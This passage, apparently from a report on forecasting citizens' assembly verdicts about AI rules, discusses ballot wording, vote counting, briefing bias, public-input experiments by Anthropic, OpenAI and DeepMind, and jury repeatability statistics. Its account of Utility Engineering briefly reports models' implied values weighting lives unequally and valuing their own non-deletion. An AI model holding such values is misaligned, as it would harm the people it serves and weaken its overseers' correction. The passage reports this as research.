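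Assembly organisers may object to such a closed question. DemocracyNext's *Checklist for choosing and wording the Assembly question* (2023) advises against yes-or-no questions and recommends sharing the dilemma without promoting a solution. This is good advice for the remit that opens an assembly, and a forecaster needs the closed question only at the end. The members could start from "What balance do we want between the losses an AI assistant may cause and the payments it refuses?" and finish with the ballot in the table.

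A fixed ballot is hard to reconcile with the members' right to write their own. The final report of the Citizens' Assembly on Drugs Use (2024) describes how the secretariat circulated draft ballot papers before the sixth and last weekend, revised them after feedback, and let the members settle the final wording at the meeting. Any earlier forecast would have had to rely on draft wording. Organisers could compromise by reserving one question that members may add to but not alter, although this reduces the members' control.

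### How wording and counting can change the verdict

The middle limit could be put to a vote as "Should the assistant refuse any payment with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of costing the user $500?" or as "Should the assistant refuse up to a thousand payments to prevent one $500 loss?" Both questions describe the same limit, but a majority could easily say yes to the first and no to the second. The first sounds like ordinary prudence. The second makes it easier to see that a refusal may save as little as 50 cents on average, and many people would rather take that risk than make the payment by hand.

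Real survey items can have similar problems. Hewitt and colleagues reprint the chatbot questions from Meta's 2023 forum. One proposes that chatbots be "predictable and inoffensive by default", and another that all chatbots be able to give responses some people find offensive, as long as users know about it. Someone can consistently support both, so a developer who asked only one of them would get a misleading idea of what the public wants. Other items include an argument for the proposal, such as using people's past conversations "to offer the best user experience". The forum also used a fairer format, which begins "Some people think", continues "Other people think", and asks participants to place themselves on a scale between the two.

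The effect of wording is hard to isolate by comparing surveys. At a public event at Harvard, the median audience member put the chance of AI causing human extinction or severe disempowerment at 40 to 60 percent, while AI researchers answering a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) lists the altered wording and the use of answer ranges among the possible reasons for the difference. But the audience had also chosen to attend, and the surveys were more than two years apart. Organisers can measure the effect of wording directly by giving each version to a random half of the participants. If the halves reach opposite verdicts, the developer cannot safely base the limit on either result.

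The counting rule can be just as important. Suppose 38 percent of participants choose a limit of 1 in 100, 32 percent choose 1 in 1,000 and 30 percent choose 1 in 10,000. The loosest limit has the most votes, but the median is 1 in 1,000, because 62 percent want a limit at least that strict and only 30 percent want a stricter one.

When Ireland's Citizens' Assembly on Drugs Use voted on cannabis, legalisation received 36 of the 86 valid first preferences and the health-led approach 23, according to the official count. The other 27 members wanted the status quo, "tolerance" or a milder form of health diversion. In each round, the assembly eliminated the least popular option and transferred its votes to its supporters' next choices. After three eliminations, the health-led approach won by 39 to 38. If the assembly had counted only first preferences, legalisation would have won comfortably.

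In its *Statement on the Citizens' Assembly* (2023), the campaign group Crainn reads the same ballots differently, adding the nine first preferences for tolerance to the 36 for legalisation to find a majority for one or the other. The arithmetic is right, but seven of those nine members ranked the health-led approach above legalisation.

Nine ballots had dropped out by the last round because they ranked neither of the two remaining options. The Journal reported one member's complaint that the organisers had not explained the voting properly and that several people had marked only one choice. The nine ballots could have reversed the one-vote result, but they probably wouldn't have, since they came from supporters of the status quo and health diversion, and transfers from these two groups never went directly to legalisation. Still, even a forecaster who was sure of the members' opinions would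 have had good reason to put each of the final two options' chances of winning near 50 percent.

RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, explained that members first had to choose between one policy for every drug and a "hybrid" of different policies. The hybrid won with 51 of 87 votes; otherwise, there might have been no separate vote on cannabis. Among those who wanted a single policy, the health-led approach beat legalisation by 16 to 7.

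### Which questions suit a mini-public

A weekend is enough for questions where people have already experienced both sides of the trade-off. Most people have taken offence at something and have also resented being told what they may say, and most have wondered whether to trust a source. They therefore need only a short briefing before deciding how chatbots should handle offensive material, which sources chatbots should cite and whether chatbots may use a person's past conversations. These also tend to be the questions that chatbot developers face every day.

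Other questions need technical groundwork. According to Participedia, an online encyclopedia of public participation, the Shin-Kori panel received a 70-page sourcebook, eleven video lectures and a month to question experts before its three days of discussion. The Irish assembly heard from 130 contributors over six weekends and still passed its main legal question on to parliament. The guardrail threshold starts out in this group. If the predictor and its critics can agree on a table of losses and refusals, much of the groundwork is done and a weekend may be enough. If experts disagree about the figures by a factor of a hundred, members will spend their time deciding whom to believe, and a forecast of their verdict will mostly be a forecast of which experts they believe.

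Some questions concern those who can't take part, such as children, foreigners, future generations or animals. For example, a panel can include the users who would lose money to a faulty payment, but not the animals that would be harmed if the guardrail instead supervised an AI system that designs livestock housing. Organisers can partly make up for people's absence by consulting them, as the Irish assembly did through an advisory group of people with lived experience of drug use. Future generations and animals can't be consulted, so their advocates have to guess on their behalf.

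An assembly can still vote on such questions, and an examiner can score the forecast as usual. But the proxy question should specify who is deciding for whom, for example "what adults living in the United States would accept on behalf of farm animals". The score does not measure whether the exclusion weakens the verdict's authority.

### Control of the agenda and the briefing

Whoever sets the agenda and writes the briefing may be able to produce the verdict they want. In September 2007 the research firm Opinion Leader ran a deliberative consultation on nuclear power for the British government, and the result favoured the government's plans for new reactors. After a complaint from Greenpeace, the Market Research Standards Board found that the firm had broken the industry's code in one respect. According to The Independent, the board found that inaccurate, misleading or unbalanced information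 had created "a material risk of respondents being led towards a particular answer". Some of the material showed nuclear and renewable power in green, and coal, oil and gas in blue.

The government said the ruling did not undermine its decision, according to Research Live's *UK government stands by nuclear policy after MRS code breach*. Opinion Leader's Viki Cooke told Research Live (2008) that the board was "not competent to assess" deliberative methods. Neither reply shows that the briefing was fair. There was a risk that it led people, but no second group saw a balanced version, so any effect was not measured.

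Letting members choose witnesses takes some power away from the organisers, but it caused a dispute in South Australia in 2016. A jury of about 350 people considered a question that an earlier jury of 50 had produced, which asked "under what circumstances, if any," the state could pursue "the opportunity" to store nuclear waste. The word "opportunity" made storage sound attractive, but "if any" left the jurors free to refuse.

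InDaily's *Nuclear jurors question witness selection process* (2016) reports that each juror got five red stickers to mark the witnesses they wanted to hear. DemocracyCo, the firm running the jury, then added three more witnesses. Some jurors said it was trying to even up the two sides, and one felt "a little bit manipulated". The firm's chief executive replied that jurors had asked about the project's finances and the effects of radiation without choosing anyone who could explain them. Both accounts are plausible, and jurors who are new to a subject may not know which experts they need. The juror who felt manipulated told InDaily that he would have found the additions more acceptable if the firm had announced the rule beforehand. That would have been easy to do and would also have helped a forecaster.

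The jury decisively rejected the waste facility. Iain Walker, whose newDemocracy Foundation had designed the process, thought this refuted the critics who had accused it of manufacturing consent. The rejection suggests that the organisers failed to impose a pro-nuclear result, if they ever tried, but it doesn't show that the process was balanced. InDaily's *REVEALED* (2016) reports that the political scientist Haydon Manning, an expert witness to the jury, called the process chaotic and biased. The official advisory board also criticised the jury's size and the handling of witnesses, and Walker conceded that groups of 350 have a different social dynamic from groups of 50.

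Leaving a subject out of the remit can affect the outcome as much as slanting the briefing. The Irish assembly's *Draft Ballot Paper 9* notes that medicinal cannabis fell outside the assembly's terms of reference, so members took no position on it. Outsiders can also intervene. Before the last meeting, the Irish College of General Practitioners warned that legalising cannabis would be dangerous, and The Irish Times' *Citizens’ Assembly votes to end current approach to possession of drugs* (2023) suggested that this may have influenced members. The margin was one vote, so even a small influence could have changed the result.

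The Institute for Government's *Citizens' assemblies* describes the two usual safeguards. An advisory group of people with different views helps shape the topic and the materials, and the organisers publish the materials online. The organisers of the Shin-Kori poll went further by letting each side write its own chapter of the sourcebook. They reversed the order of the chapters in a random half of the copies so that neither side always came first. Experts checked the numerical claims but not the other arguments. The Shin-Kori sourcebook is probably the best model for the bill-payment question, with one chapter by people who want strict limits and another by people who think needless refusals are the greater nuisance.

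An advisory group helps only if the opposing sides accept it. Asia Business Daily reports that during South Korea's deliberations on spent nuclear fuel in 2020, the chairman of the overseeing committee resigned, saying that the government had formed an unrepresentative committee. The energy ministry had deliberately appointed neutral experts instead of advocates. *Expansion Deliberation Process, 150 Citizen Participants OT on 27th*, in the same newspaper, reports that anti-nuclear groups refused to take part. A boycott like this can leave one side poorly argued, so a forecaster who learns of one should expect opinion to move towards the side that took part.

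A company testing a predictor has an extra reason not to be involved in the briefing, because a one-sided booklet makes the verdict easier to predict and could raise the predictor's score without improving the predictor. The table of losses and refusals raises the same problem, since the predictor's output would become evidence for the people whose decision it is forecasting. The advisory group should have outside experts check the table and, where they disagree with the predictor's figures, print theirs alongside.

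## Learning from experiments that turned public input into rules for AI

AI developers have asked members of the public how chatbots should behave, and some have trained models or revised their rules using the answers. Such an experiment helps with forecasting only if it produces a verdict that someone could have predicted. It is more useful if the organisers ran the process more than once, because a single run cannot show how much the result depends on who took part. If they trained a model on the result, someone should check that the model follows the public's view on cases the participants never considered.

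### Collecting votes on statements

Anthropic, which develops the Claude chatbots, ran one of the most fully documented experiments with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population on age, gender, income and geography. They screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor talked about it with family and friends. A pilot without this filter had produced poor data, even though the researchers tried to explain the subject to participants. A mini-public would have kept these people and briefed them at greater length.

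The participants used Polis, a website where people write short statements and vote on one another's. They could agree, disagree or pass on statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things", and after 30 votes they could add their own. The researchers wrote the first 21 statements, basing seven on Anthropic's existing principles. They removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and requests that new principles could not satisfy, such as one for the AI to report illegal activity. The participants cast 38,252 votes on the remaining 275 statements, or about 38 per person.

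Polis then groups people who voted alike, and here it found two groups. To choose among the statements, Huang and colleagues used a score called group-aware consensus (GAC). It multiplies the estimated chances that a random member of each group agrees:

GAC = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

Suppose group A is twice the size of group B. If 86 percent of each group agree with a statement, it scores 0.74. If 98 percent of A and 62 percent of B agree with a second statement, overall support is still 86 percent, but the score is only 0.61. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the first statement would have qualified. This makes it hard for a large group to outvote a small one. The score also depends on how many groups the software finds, since three groups at 86 percent would give 0.64, below the cut-off.

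The researchers chose the cut-off to match the length of Anthropic's standard constitution, the list of principles on which it already trained Claude. That list contained 95 distinct ideas, so they took the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95 as well. They merged overlapping statements and reworded them as instructions, changing "AI should be respectful", for example, to "Choose the response that is most respectful". About half the concepts in the public constitution also appear in the standard one. The public version puts more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

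### What Polis leaves out

Polis didn't give participants balanced briefings, experts to question or a way to answer one another's arguments, and nobody voted again after a discussion. One objection is that Polis finds patterns of agreement without people reaching agreement. Two people may both vote for respectful answers, though one means politeness and the other frankness, and they will never find out that they disagree.

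Huang and colleagues accept much of this. They suggest adding deliberation in future, and they note that people who share a principle may disagree about how to apply it. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. For example, the public constitution favours answers that are as objective as possible and answers that are friendly, and these principles can conflict when a user asks for an opinion on a bad novel.

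A developer may not need a weekend of discussion to justify a rule that nearly everyone already supports in a Polis vote. Most of the votes were lopsided, with a median gap of 75 percentage points between agreement and disagreement, though some of that consensus probably comes from the abstract wording. The selection rule then drops the statements that divide the groups, which are the ones where deliberation would have been most useful.

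A forecaster could have predicted the votes on the 21 starting statements, but not on those that participants had yet to write. It would also have been a forecast of people's current opinions rather than the opinions they would hold after deliberating. The paper reports only one run, so we don't know how many of the same principles another sample of a thousand Americans would have chosen.

### Training a model on the public's principles

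The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the random seeds. They used Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, in which a model writes pairs of answers to a prompt and an AI judge picks the one that better fits a principle. Developers train a scoring model on these choices, then train the chatbot to earn high scores.

| | Public constitution | Standard constitution |
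|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language test (MMLU), percent correct | 72.3 | 72.4 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K), percent correct | 85.6 | 85.2 |
| Helpfulness, Elo score | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness, Elo score | 0 | 22 |

Elo scores summarise which model's answers human raters preferred. The 22-point gap in harmlessness was barely statistically significant, and means that raters would prefer the standard model about 53 percent of the time. The model that used the public's principles therefore lost little or no ability, and at most a little harmlessness.

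The models differed more on social bias. The researchers asked questions that can't be answered from the information given, so a model that answers anyway may be relying on a stereotype. The public model was less biased on all nine dimensions tested, which included age, religion and nationality, and the improvement was comparatively large for disability. Huang and colleagues suggest that the public's emphasis on accessibility may explain this. That is plausible, but only one model was trained on each constitution, so some of the difference could be due to chance in training.

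On political questions, both models' answers were closer to those of liberal Americans than to those of conservatives. The public model's answers were two to three percentage points less representative of every group than the other model's, from very liberal to very conservative. The researchers' explanation is that the public model declined to give opinions more often. If the public wants a neutral chatbot, a model that follows public input will answer surveys differently than the public does. A developer should therefore ask people how the chatbot ought to respond rather than assume it should share the majority's opinions.

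Huang and colleagues acknowledge that none of these tests measured whether the public model follows the public constitution. In an informal check, they typed in one of the constitution's principles and got a reply agreeing with it, but a model can produce such a reply and still break the principle. Raters were already comparing the two models' answers, 500 times for each pair of models. To check this better, the researchers could have used much the same setup, showing pairs of answers on topics that no statement mentioned to a new sample of Americans and asking which answer they wanted a chatbot to give.

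### OpenAI's grants and the Model Spec

In 2023 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, offered other people ten grants of $100,000 to try out democratic ways to decide how AI should behave. The grants paid for prototypes of a process rather than one decision about ChatGPT, so there was no single decision to forecast or repeat. OpenAI's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* describes a talk on the same theme by Siddarth and Huang, which opened the company's discussion forum. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) reports that by February 2025 the company was running its own pilot studies, in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules.

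OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) describes a fuller attempt. More than 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States, each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree. They ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their ranking.

OpenAI compared these rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, by having a reasoning model use the Spec to rank the same four answers. Its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80 percent of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

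The 80 percent figure is hard to interpret. OpenAI points out that the ranking model had already learned from data on human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. The model might have agreed with most participants regardless of the Spec's content. Rerunning it with an altered Spec would show how much the document matters. The figure would also be easier to interpret alongside the rate at which two participants agree with each other, because no single ranking can match the preferences of people who disagree.

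OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed amendments in two ways. A researcher read the responses and drafted changes. Separately, a model proposed changes and kept those that brought the ranking model into closer agreement with the participants. The researcher inferred from one conversation that participants would want a chatbot to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated method missed this, but it can handle far more responses.

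Staff then weighed the proposals against safety policy, planned product changes and risks that individual rankings don't reveal, such as large-scale targeted political persuasion. They adopted some, deferred some and rejected some. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the resulting updates covered political content.

This format suits forecasting because OpenAI fixed the four answers before anyone ranked them. A forecaster could have given a probability that most participants would rank answer B above answer C. But the participants worked alone, and OpenAI says better methods would give people more context and more time to deliberate. The February pilots involved a similar number of people, but a true repeat would put the same prompts to a new sample. OpenAI also did not take its final proposals back to the participants. Its comparison tests how one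 model interprets the Spec, so it doesn't show whether ChatGPT answers new prompts as the participants would want.

OpenAI released the participants' responses, and Huang and colleagues released the Polis votes. Developers could use both datasets to give a predictor practice, provided they make sure the results were not in its training data.

### Public input in 2026

The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 shows no sign of a public vote. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, the company asked outside experts and earlier Claude models for feedback. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) thank many Anthropic staff and 16 outside commenters, including a bishop and a priest. Among the staff are Durmus, Ganguli and Tamkin, who had worked on the public constitution, and Leike, who had proposed simulating mini-publics. They may have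 brought ideas from the earlier experiment to the new document, but that would be hard to trace.

Anthropic also replaced its list of separate principles with long explanations of why Claude should behave in certain ways, so it could no longer simply swap in 95 popular ideas. Forecasts can't be scored against this kind of consultation, because the commenters didn't vote and the authors decided which comments to use.

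*Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, objects that a document as thorough as Claude's constitution can appear to settle questions that the public should still be debating. Anthropic argues that publishing the constitution helps people tell which of Claude's behaviours are intended and give useful feedback. Both can be true, since people can criticise a document without having the power to change it. OpenAI remains committed to public input, and its *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the feedback mechanisms it is investing in.

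### Training on a simulated assembly

Training a model directly on public verdicts requires thousands of verdicts, which Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) produced in *Utility Engineering* by simulating the citizens. They had studied how language models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving a child from a terminal illness and saving an OpenAI model from deletion. Some of the values implied were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices, for example, appeared to give one Japanese life about as much weight as ten American ones. The researchers wanted to replace such preferences with those of a citizens' assembly.

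For each question, they drew ten profiles from US census data, with details such as age, occupation, income and state, and added a political party to each. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, played all ten people. In each of two discussion turns, one randomly chosen member gave a view in one to three sentences. All ten then voted.

A later version of *Utility Engineering* (2025) dropped this brief discussion. Six personas voted on each question, with Democrats and Republicans equally likely to be drawn. The prompt included instructions not to assume far-left views for Democrats or moderate views for Republicans, which may have made the simulated Republicans more extreme than the simulated Democrats.

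The researchers used the votes to train a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. If four of the six personas choose the first outcome, the target probability p is 0.67. Training then minimises

−p log P(first) − (1 − p) log P(second),

where P is the probability that the smaller model gives to each answer. The expression is lowest when P(first) is also 0.67, so the model learns how divided the personas were as well as which side won.

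The model's agreement with the simulated majority on questions kept out of training rose from 41.7 to 79.6 percent in the first version and from 73.2 to 90.6 percent in the later version. Guessing between two outcomes would score about 50 percent, so the first version's starting figure of 41.7 percent may partly reflect something other than values. The later version documents one possible cause, which is that many models tend to pick the same letter whichever outcome it stands for. Both versions also report less political bias after training.

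The test questions were new pairs of the same 373 outcomes used in the training questions. In the later version, each outcome appeared in about 55 training questions on average. So a model could do well by learning how the personas value each outcome, without being able to judge an outcome it had never seen.

A more serious limitation is that no real citizens voted. The 90.6 percent figure measures agreement with another language model impersonating six Americans, and it would be just as high if the impersonations were nothing like the people they were meant to represent.

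This resembles the forecasting proposal in form, since a model learns from thousands of verdicts and then predicts others it hasn't seen. The reported procedure draws one set of personas for each question. Repeating the simulated votes with new personas would also have taken little compute, and it would have been worthwhile because majorities among six personas are unstable. If 60 percent of all possible personas prefer one outcome, six chosen at random will give it a majority only 54 percent of the time and will tie 28 percent of the time.

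### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine mediates between real people. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) named it after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* reports their tests of it with 5,734 participants in the United Kingdom.

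In a typical session, about five people each privately write a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and the system uses these predictions to run a simulated election. The participants then rank the leading drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The system produces revised statements, and the participants rank those too. The whole round takes about 15 minutes.

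The second model is a small forecaster of group decisions. It has just read the group members' opinions, so its task is much easier than predicting the decisions of an assembly whose members nobody has met.

Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators by training one member of each of 75 groups to write group statements, with a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statements 56 percent of the time. The human mediators were not professionals and had no chance to revise their statements after criticism.

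Groups that used the machine also became less divided. After mediation, the majority's lead over the minority on an issue grew by about eight percentage points, but it did not change in groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions. Mediation therefore seems to do more than show people what others think. The effect may not require an AI, since opinions converged similarly when a human mediator's statement won.

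In April and May 2023, the researchers held a virtual citizens' assembly. The Sortition Foundation, which organises citizens' assemblies, recruited 200 people who were representative of the UK population. They met online for three weekly one-hour sessions and discussed nine questions in small groups. Five positions gained support:

| Position | Support before (percent) | Support after (percent) |
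|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60 | 75 |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39 | 51 |
| Encourage national pride | 42 | 57 |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77 | 85 |
| Reach net zero | 75 | 80 |

The evidence is stronger for prisons and asylum than for the other three. Views on Brexit did not change, and opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33 to 41 percent, although the change in ratings was not statistically significant. The figures are not adjusted for the change in a control group, so the discussions may not account for all of the shift in opinion.

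Biased statements could also have pushed people in one direction. Tessler and colleagues found no significant link between the lean of the machine's statements and the shift in people's opinions. But the estimate was in the direction expected from bias (p = 0.15), so a modest effect remains possible.

The assembly had no experts or fact-finding stage, and its members never spoke to one another directly. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, accepts the statistical results but argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in deliberation. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that private mediation may lose some benefits of meeting in person. They also warn that the machine does not check facts, so ill-informed opinions may produce an ill-informed statement.

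For forecasting, the virtual assembly is still the most useful of these experiments, because it recorded real people's ratings of nine fixed positions before and after they exchanged views. A forecaster who expected every initial majority to hold would have been wrong about at least asylum and national pride. The researchers convened the full assembly only once, but its small groups all discussed the same questions, so their results can be compared. Three earlier cohorts showed similar gains in agreement on other questions.

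Tessler and colleagues also tested the machine on topics missing from its training data, and participants still endorsed the revised statements. This shows that it can write acceptable statements on new subjects, but not that it can predict what the public will decide. Members may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly, yet remain split on the policy. To forecast the policy verdict, a forecaster should therefore predict the members' final ratings rather than the statement's wording.

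## Estimating how far two bodies given the same question would agree

Suppose a predictor names the winning side in 70 percent of assembly votes. An examiner cannot tell whether this is good without knowing how often a second assembly, run under the same protocol, would have voted the same way as the first. If the two would always agree, the predictor has missed three votes in ten that it could have got right. If they would agree only 60 percent of the time, no predictor could expect to be right on more than about 72 percent of votes, so 70 percent is close to the best possible. A developer who doesn't estimate this ceiling, the repeatability limit, may reject a good predictor for errors caused by chance differences between assemblies.

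### What can differ between two runs

Two assemblies that follow the same protocol have different members and different small groups, and one persuasive speaker may sway a whole group. The moderators, the experts and the slant of the briefing may also differ.

How much of this counts towards the limit depends on the proxy question. If the protocol names five witnesses and includes the final text of the booklet, a twin assembly has the same witnesses and booklet, and only the members and their discussions vary. If the protocol requires only "experts approved by an advisory group", another advisory group might approve different people, and a forecaster has to allow for that. Fixing more details makes a verdict easier to repeat, but it also narrows the verdict to what people think after hearing those five witnesses.

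Verdicts also go out of date, so organisers who want to measure repeatability should run the two bodies at about the same time. Otherwise, a change in public opinion could make the method look unreliable.

### How small groups enlarge the sampling error

Let p be the share of the population that would support a proposal after deliberating. If organisers draw n people at random and these people never influence one another, the variance of the share in favour is p(1 − p)/n.

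Discussion in small groups increases this variance. When organisers assign people to groups at random, members of the same group start out no more alike than strangers. They then hear the same speakers, and Goyal and colleagues found that their opinions tend to shift towards the view expressed in their group. Let ρ be the correlation between the final opinions of two people in the same group. It is 0 if sharing a group makes no difference and 1 if every group ends up unanimous.

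In a group of m people, the number of supporters has a variance made up of m individual variances, each p(1 − p), and m(m − 1) covariances, each ρp(1 − p). Adding these over all n/m groups and dividing by n² gives the variance of the share:

variance = p(1 − p)/n × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Suppose, for illustration, that true support is 54 percent and an assembly of 100 people talks in groups of 8 with ρ = 0.10. The first factor is 0.54 × 0.46/100, or 0.00248, and the bracket is 1.7. The standard error is the square root of their product, about 6.5 percentage points, which is the same as for 59 people who never influenced one another.

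True support is 4 points, or about 0.62 standard errors, above half. Assuming a normal distribution, the assembly has a 73 percent chance of finding a majority in favour. Two such assemblies agree if both find a majority or neither does, and the probability of this is 0.73² + 0.27², or about 61 percent.

Now suppose a deliberative poll draws 500 people from the same population and puts them in groups of 12, with ρ = 0.05. The bracket is 1.55 and the standard error is about 2.8 points. The poll finds the majority 93 percent of the time, and two such polls agree about 86 percent of the time. Their shares would still typically differ by about 4 points, so nobody could reliably forecast the share to within a point.

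### The best possible Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared penalty introduced earlier, on which answering 50 percent every time scores 0.25. If an event has a true probability q and the forecaster says f, the expected penalty is

q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f² = q(1 − q) + (f − q)²

The last term is zero when the forecaster says exactly q, which leaves q(1 − q) as the best score anyone can expect. This is 0.73 × 0.27, or about 0.197, for the assembly and about 0.069 for the poll. A predictor that scored 0.20 on questions like these would have almost no room to improve for the assembly, but its penalty for the poll would be nearly three times the minimum.

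The limit changes quickly with the true level of support. The table keeps the other assumptions the same:

| True support (percent) | Two assemblies agree (percent) | Best Brier score, assembly | Two polls agree (percent) | Best Brier score, poll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 53 | 0.235 | 64 | 0.180 |
| 54 | 61 | 0.197 | 86 | 0.069 |
| 60 | 89 | 0.055 | Over 99 | Under 0.001 |

Nobody observes true support, but an examiner who has pairs of twin bodies can still estimate the best possible Brier score by halving the share of questions on which the twins disagree. If each twin says yes with probability q, the two disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), which is exactly twice that score. This works for a mixture of close and lopsided questions because the relation holds for each question and therefore for their average.

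A real assembly's verdict does surprisingly badly by this measure as a forecast of the verdict of a second assembly given the same question. The forecast is always 0 or 100 percent, so it incurs a penalty of 1 whenever the two assemblies disagree. With 54 percent support, its expected score is 0.39, much worse than answering 50 percent every time. A predictor that gives sensible probabilities could therefore forecast the second assembly better than the first assembly's verdict does, even if it knows nothing about the subject.

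The formula leaves out anything that influences everyone in one run, such as a particularly eloquent witness. If such influences shift the result by a further 3 points (one standard deviation) from run to run, agreement between the two polls falls from 86 to 73 percent. Recruiting more people helps only a little, since even two infinitely large polls would agree just 83 percent of the time. Agreement rises if organisers match each panel to the population on opinions as well as age and sex, because the two panels then start out more alike than two purely random draws.

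### The same people, twice

Knowing whether one group would repeat its own decision helps when comparing different panels. In *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*, Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021) brought online juries back to judge a case similar to one they had already discussed, changing the members' pseudonyms so that they would not realise they had worked together before. The experiment involved 1,403 participants and 259 trials, according to JD Supra, which publishes articles for lawyers.

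The juries were as consistent as individuals. Earlier research had suggested they would be inconsistent, because whoever happens to speak first can start a cascade that leads the same people to a different decision. Combining the members' views without discussion gave less consistent results.

This consistency is more useful to a forecaster who knows who is on the jury than to one who doesn't, because Hu and colleagues attribute part of it to discussion strengthening the initial majority. Two juries from the same town could therefore each be consistent and still disagree with each other. A jury that starts 9 to 8 in favour may end nearly unanimous in favour, and would do so again, while another might start 9 to 8 against and end nearly unanimous against.

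### Different people, same programme

The closest case to a matched pair is two citizens' juries on the use of health records, held in Greater Manchester. *Investigating the Extent to Which Patients Should Control Access to Patient Records* (Tully, Bozentko and colleagues, 2018) reports that organisers chose two panels of 18 from the same 355 applicants and balanced both on age, gender, ethnicity, education and attitude to privacy. Both juries followed the same three-day programme with the same five witnesses, though one person left each jury after the first day, leaving 17.

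Jurors said before and after which organisations should have access to records stripped of names and addresses. The table gives the number in favour, out of 17:

| Who would have access | Jury 1, before and after | Jury 2, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Health service staff deciding which services to fund | 10, 15 | 7, 17 |
| Health service staff researching prescriptions | 15, 15 | 14, 17 |
| University staff researching prescriptions | 9, 15 | 14, 14 |
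| Local authorities planning care homes | 4, 10 | 6, 6 |
| A private company comparing hospitals' surgical deaths | 5, 10 | 1, 6 |
| An insurer setting premiums | 2, 3 | 0, 1 |
| A drug company considering new research | 7, 12 | 5, 10 |

The two juries' final majorities matched on five of the seven questions. On the other two, local authorities and the private company, one jury split 10–7 and the other 6–11. Their majorities had matched on six questions before the programme, so deliberation did not bring the verdicts closer overall. Halving the disagreement rate of two in seven gives a best possible Brier score of about 0.14, but this is a very rough estimate because it comes from seven related questions and one pair of juries.

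With only 17 people in each body, chance in who was selected could easily produce both splits. Even without any discussion, two random samples of that size from one population divided about evenly would differ by four votes or more over a fifth of the time.

Support for the private company rose by five votes in each jury, but the juries finished on opposite sides because they had started four votes apart. Support for the drug company also rose by five votes in both, so the change of opinion was repeatable here even where the verdict was not. A forecaster who saw the jurors' first questionnaire would therefore have had a better chance than one who knew only the protocol. Because the two forecasters have different repeatability limits, an examiner has to decide in advance which information the forecaster will receive.

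This would not have helped for local authorities. Support rose from 4 to 10 in one jury and stayed at 6 in the other, where three people changed their minds in each direction.

Jury 1's verdict on patient choice also depended on which vote was counted. In a private ballot while the jury was writing its report, eight members wanted the health service to publish its plans without giving patients a choice. On the final questionnaire, only two did. Some jurors said they had changed their minds during the discussion.

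### Two cities and one split over recruitment

Another pair of juries considered whether an AI system should explain its decisions if this makes it less accurate. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on 18 people in Manchester and 18 in Coventry, who spent five days on the subject in February 2019. The two juries had the same facilitators, materials and presentations.

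Jurors in Manchester and Coventry chose among three systems for each of four uses. System A gave a full explanation but was less accurate than a human expert, B gave a partial explanation and was as accurate as the expert, and C was the most accurate but gave no explanation. The two juries voted similarly on diagnosing strokes, matching kidneys to patients and handling criminal offenders. For screening job applicants, Manchester's jurors split equally among the three systems, while 14 of the 18 in Coventry chose B.

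If the two cities shared the same underlying opinion and jurors did not influence one another, a gap as wide as 6 votes against 14 would arise about 1 percent of the time. If jurors influenced one another slightly, giving a correlation of 0.05 between any two members of the same jury, the chance would rise to about 6 percent. Such a gap could have appeared in any of four scenarios, which makes seeing at least one more likely. Manchester and Coventry may also have different views on recruitment.

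Two juries can vote similarly and still pick different winners. The combined totals for criminal justice were 15 for A, 13 for B and 8 for C, so moving two votes from A to B would have put B first. For strokes and kidneys, 31 and 33 of the 36 jurors chose C, and no plausible new draw of jurors would have reversed the result.

The content of written recommendations may vary less between bodies than the level of support behind them. In *Sharing administrative health data with private industry*, two Australian juries with different demographics made similar recommendations, although the strength of their support for sharing varied widely. A forecaster would have predicted the conditions they set, such as tight regulation and a benefit to the public, more easily than the size of the majority.

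### Different towns and dates

Agreement is much weaker when the setting changes too. Degeling, Leask and colleagues (2023), in *Public values to guide childhood vaccination mandates*, convened four Australian juries between May 2021 and June 2022. Each met for a weekend to consider whether parents who do not vaccinate their children should face penalties. The votes for and against were:

| Proposal | Canberra | Launceston | Cairns | Melbourne |
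|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have some mandate | 7–6 | 9–0 | 13–1 | 13–0 |
| Withhold family payments | 2–11 | 9–0 | 6–8 | 11–2 |
| Bar children from early education | 5–8 | 9–0 | 7–7 | 6–7 |
| Bar children from school | 2–11 | 0–9 | 4–9 | 7–6 |
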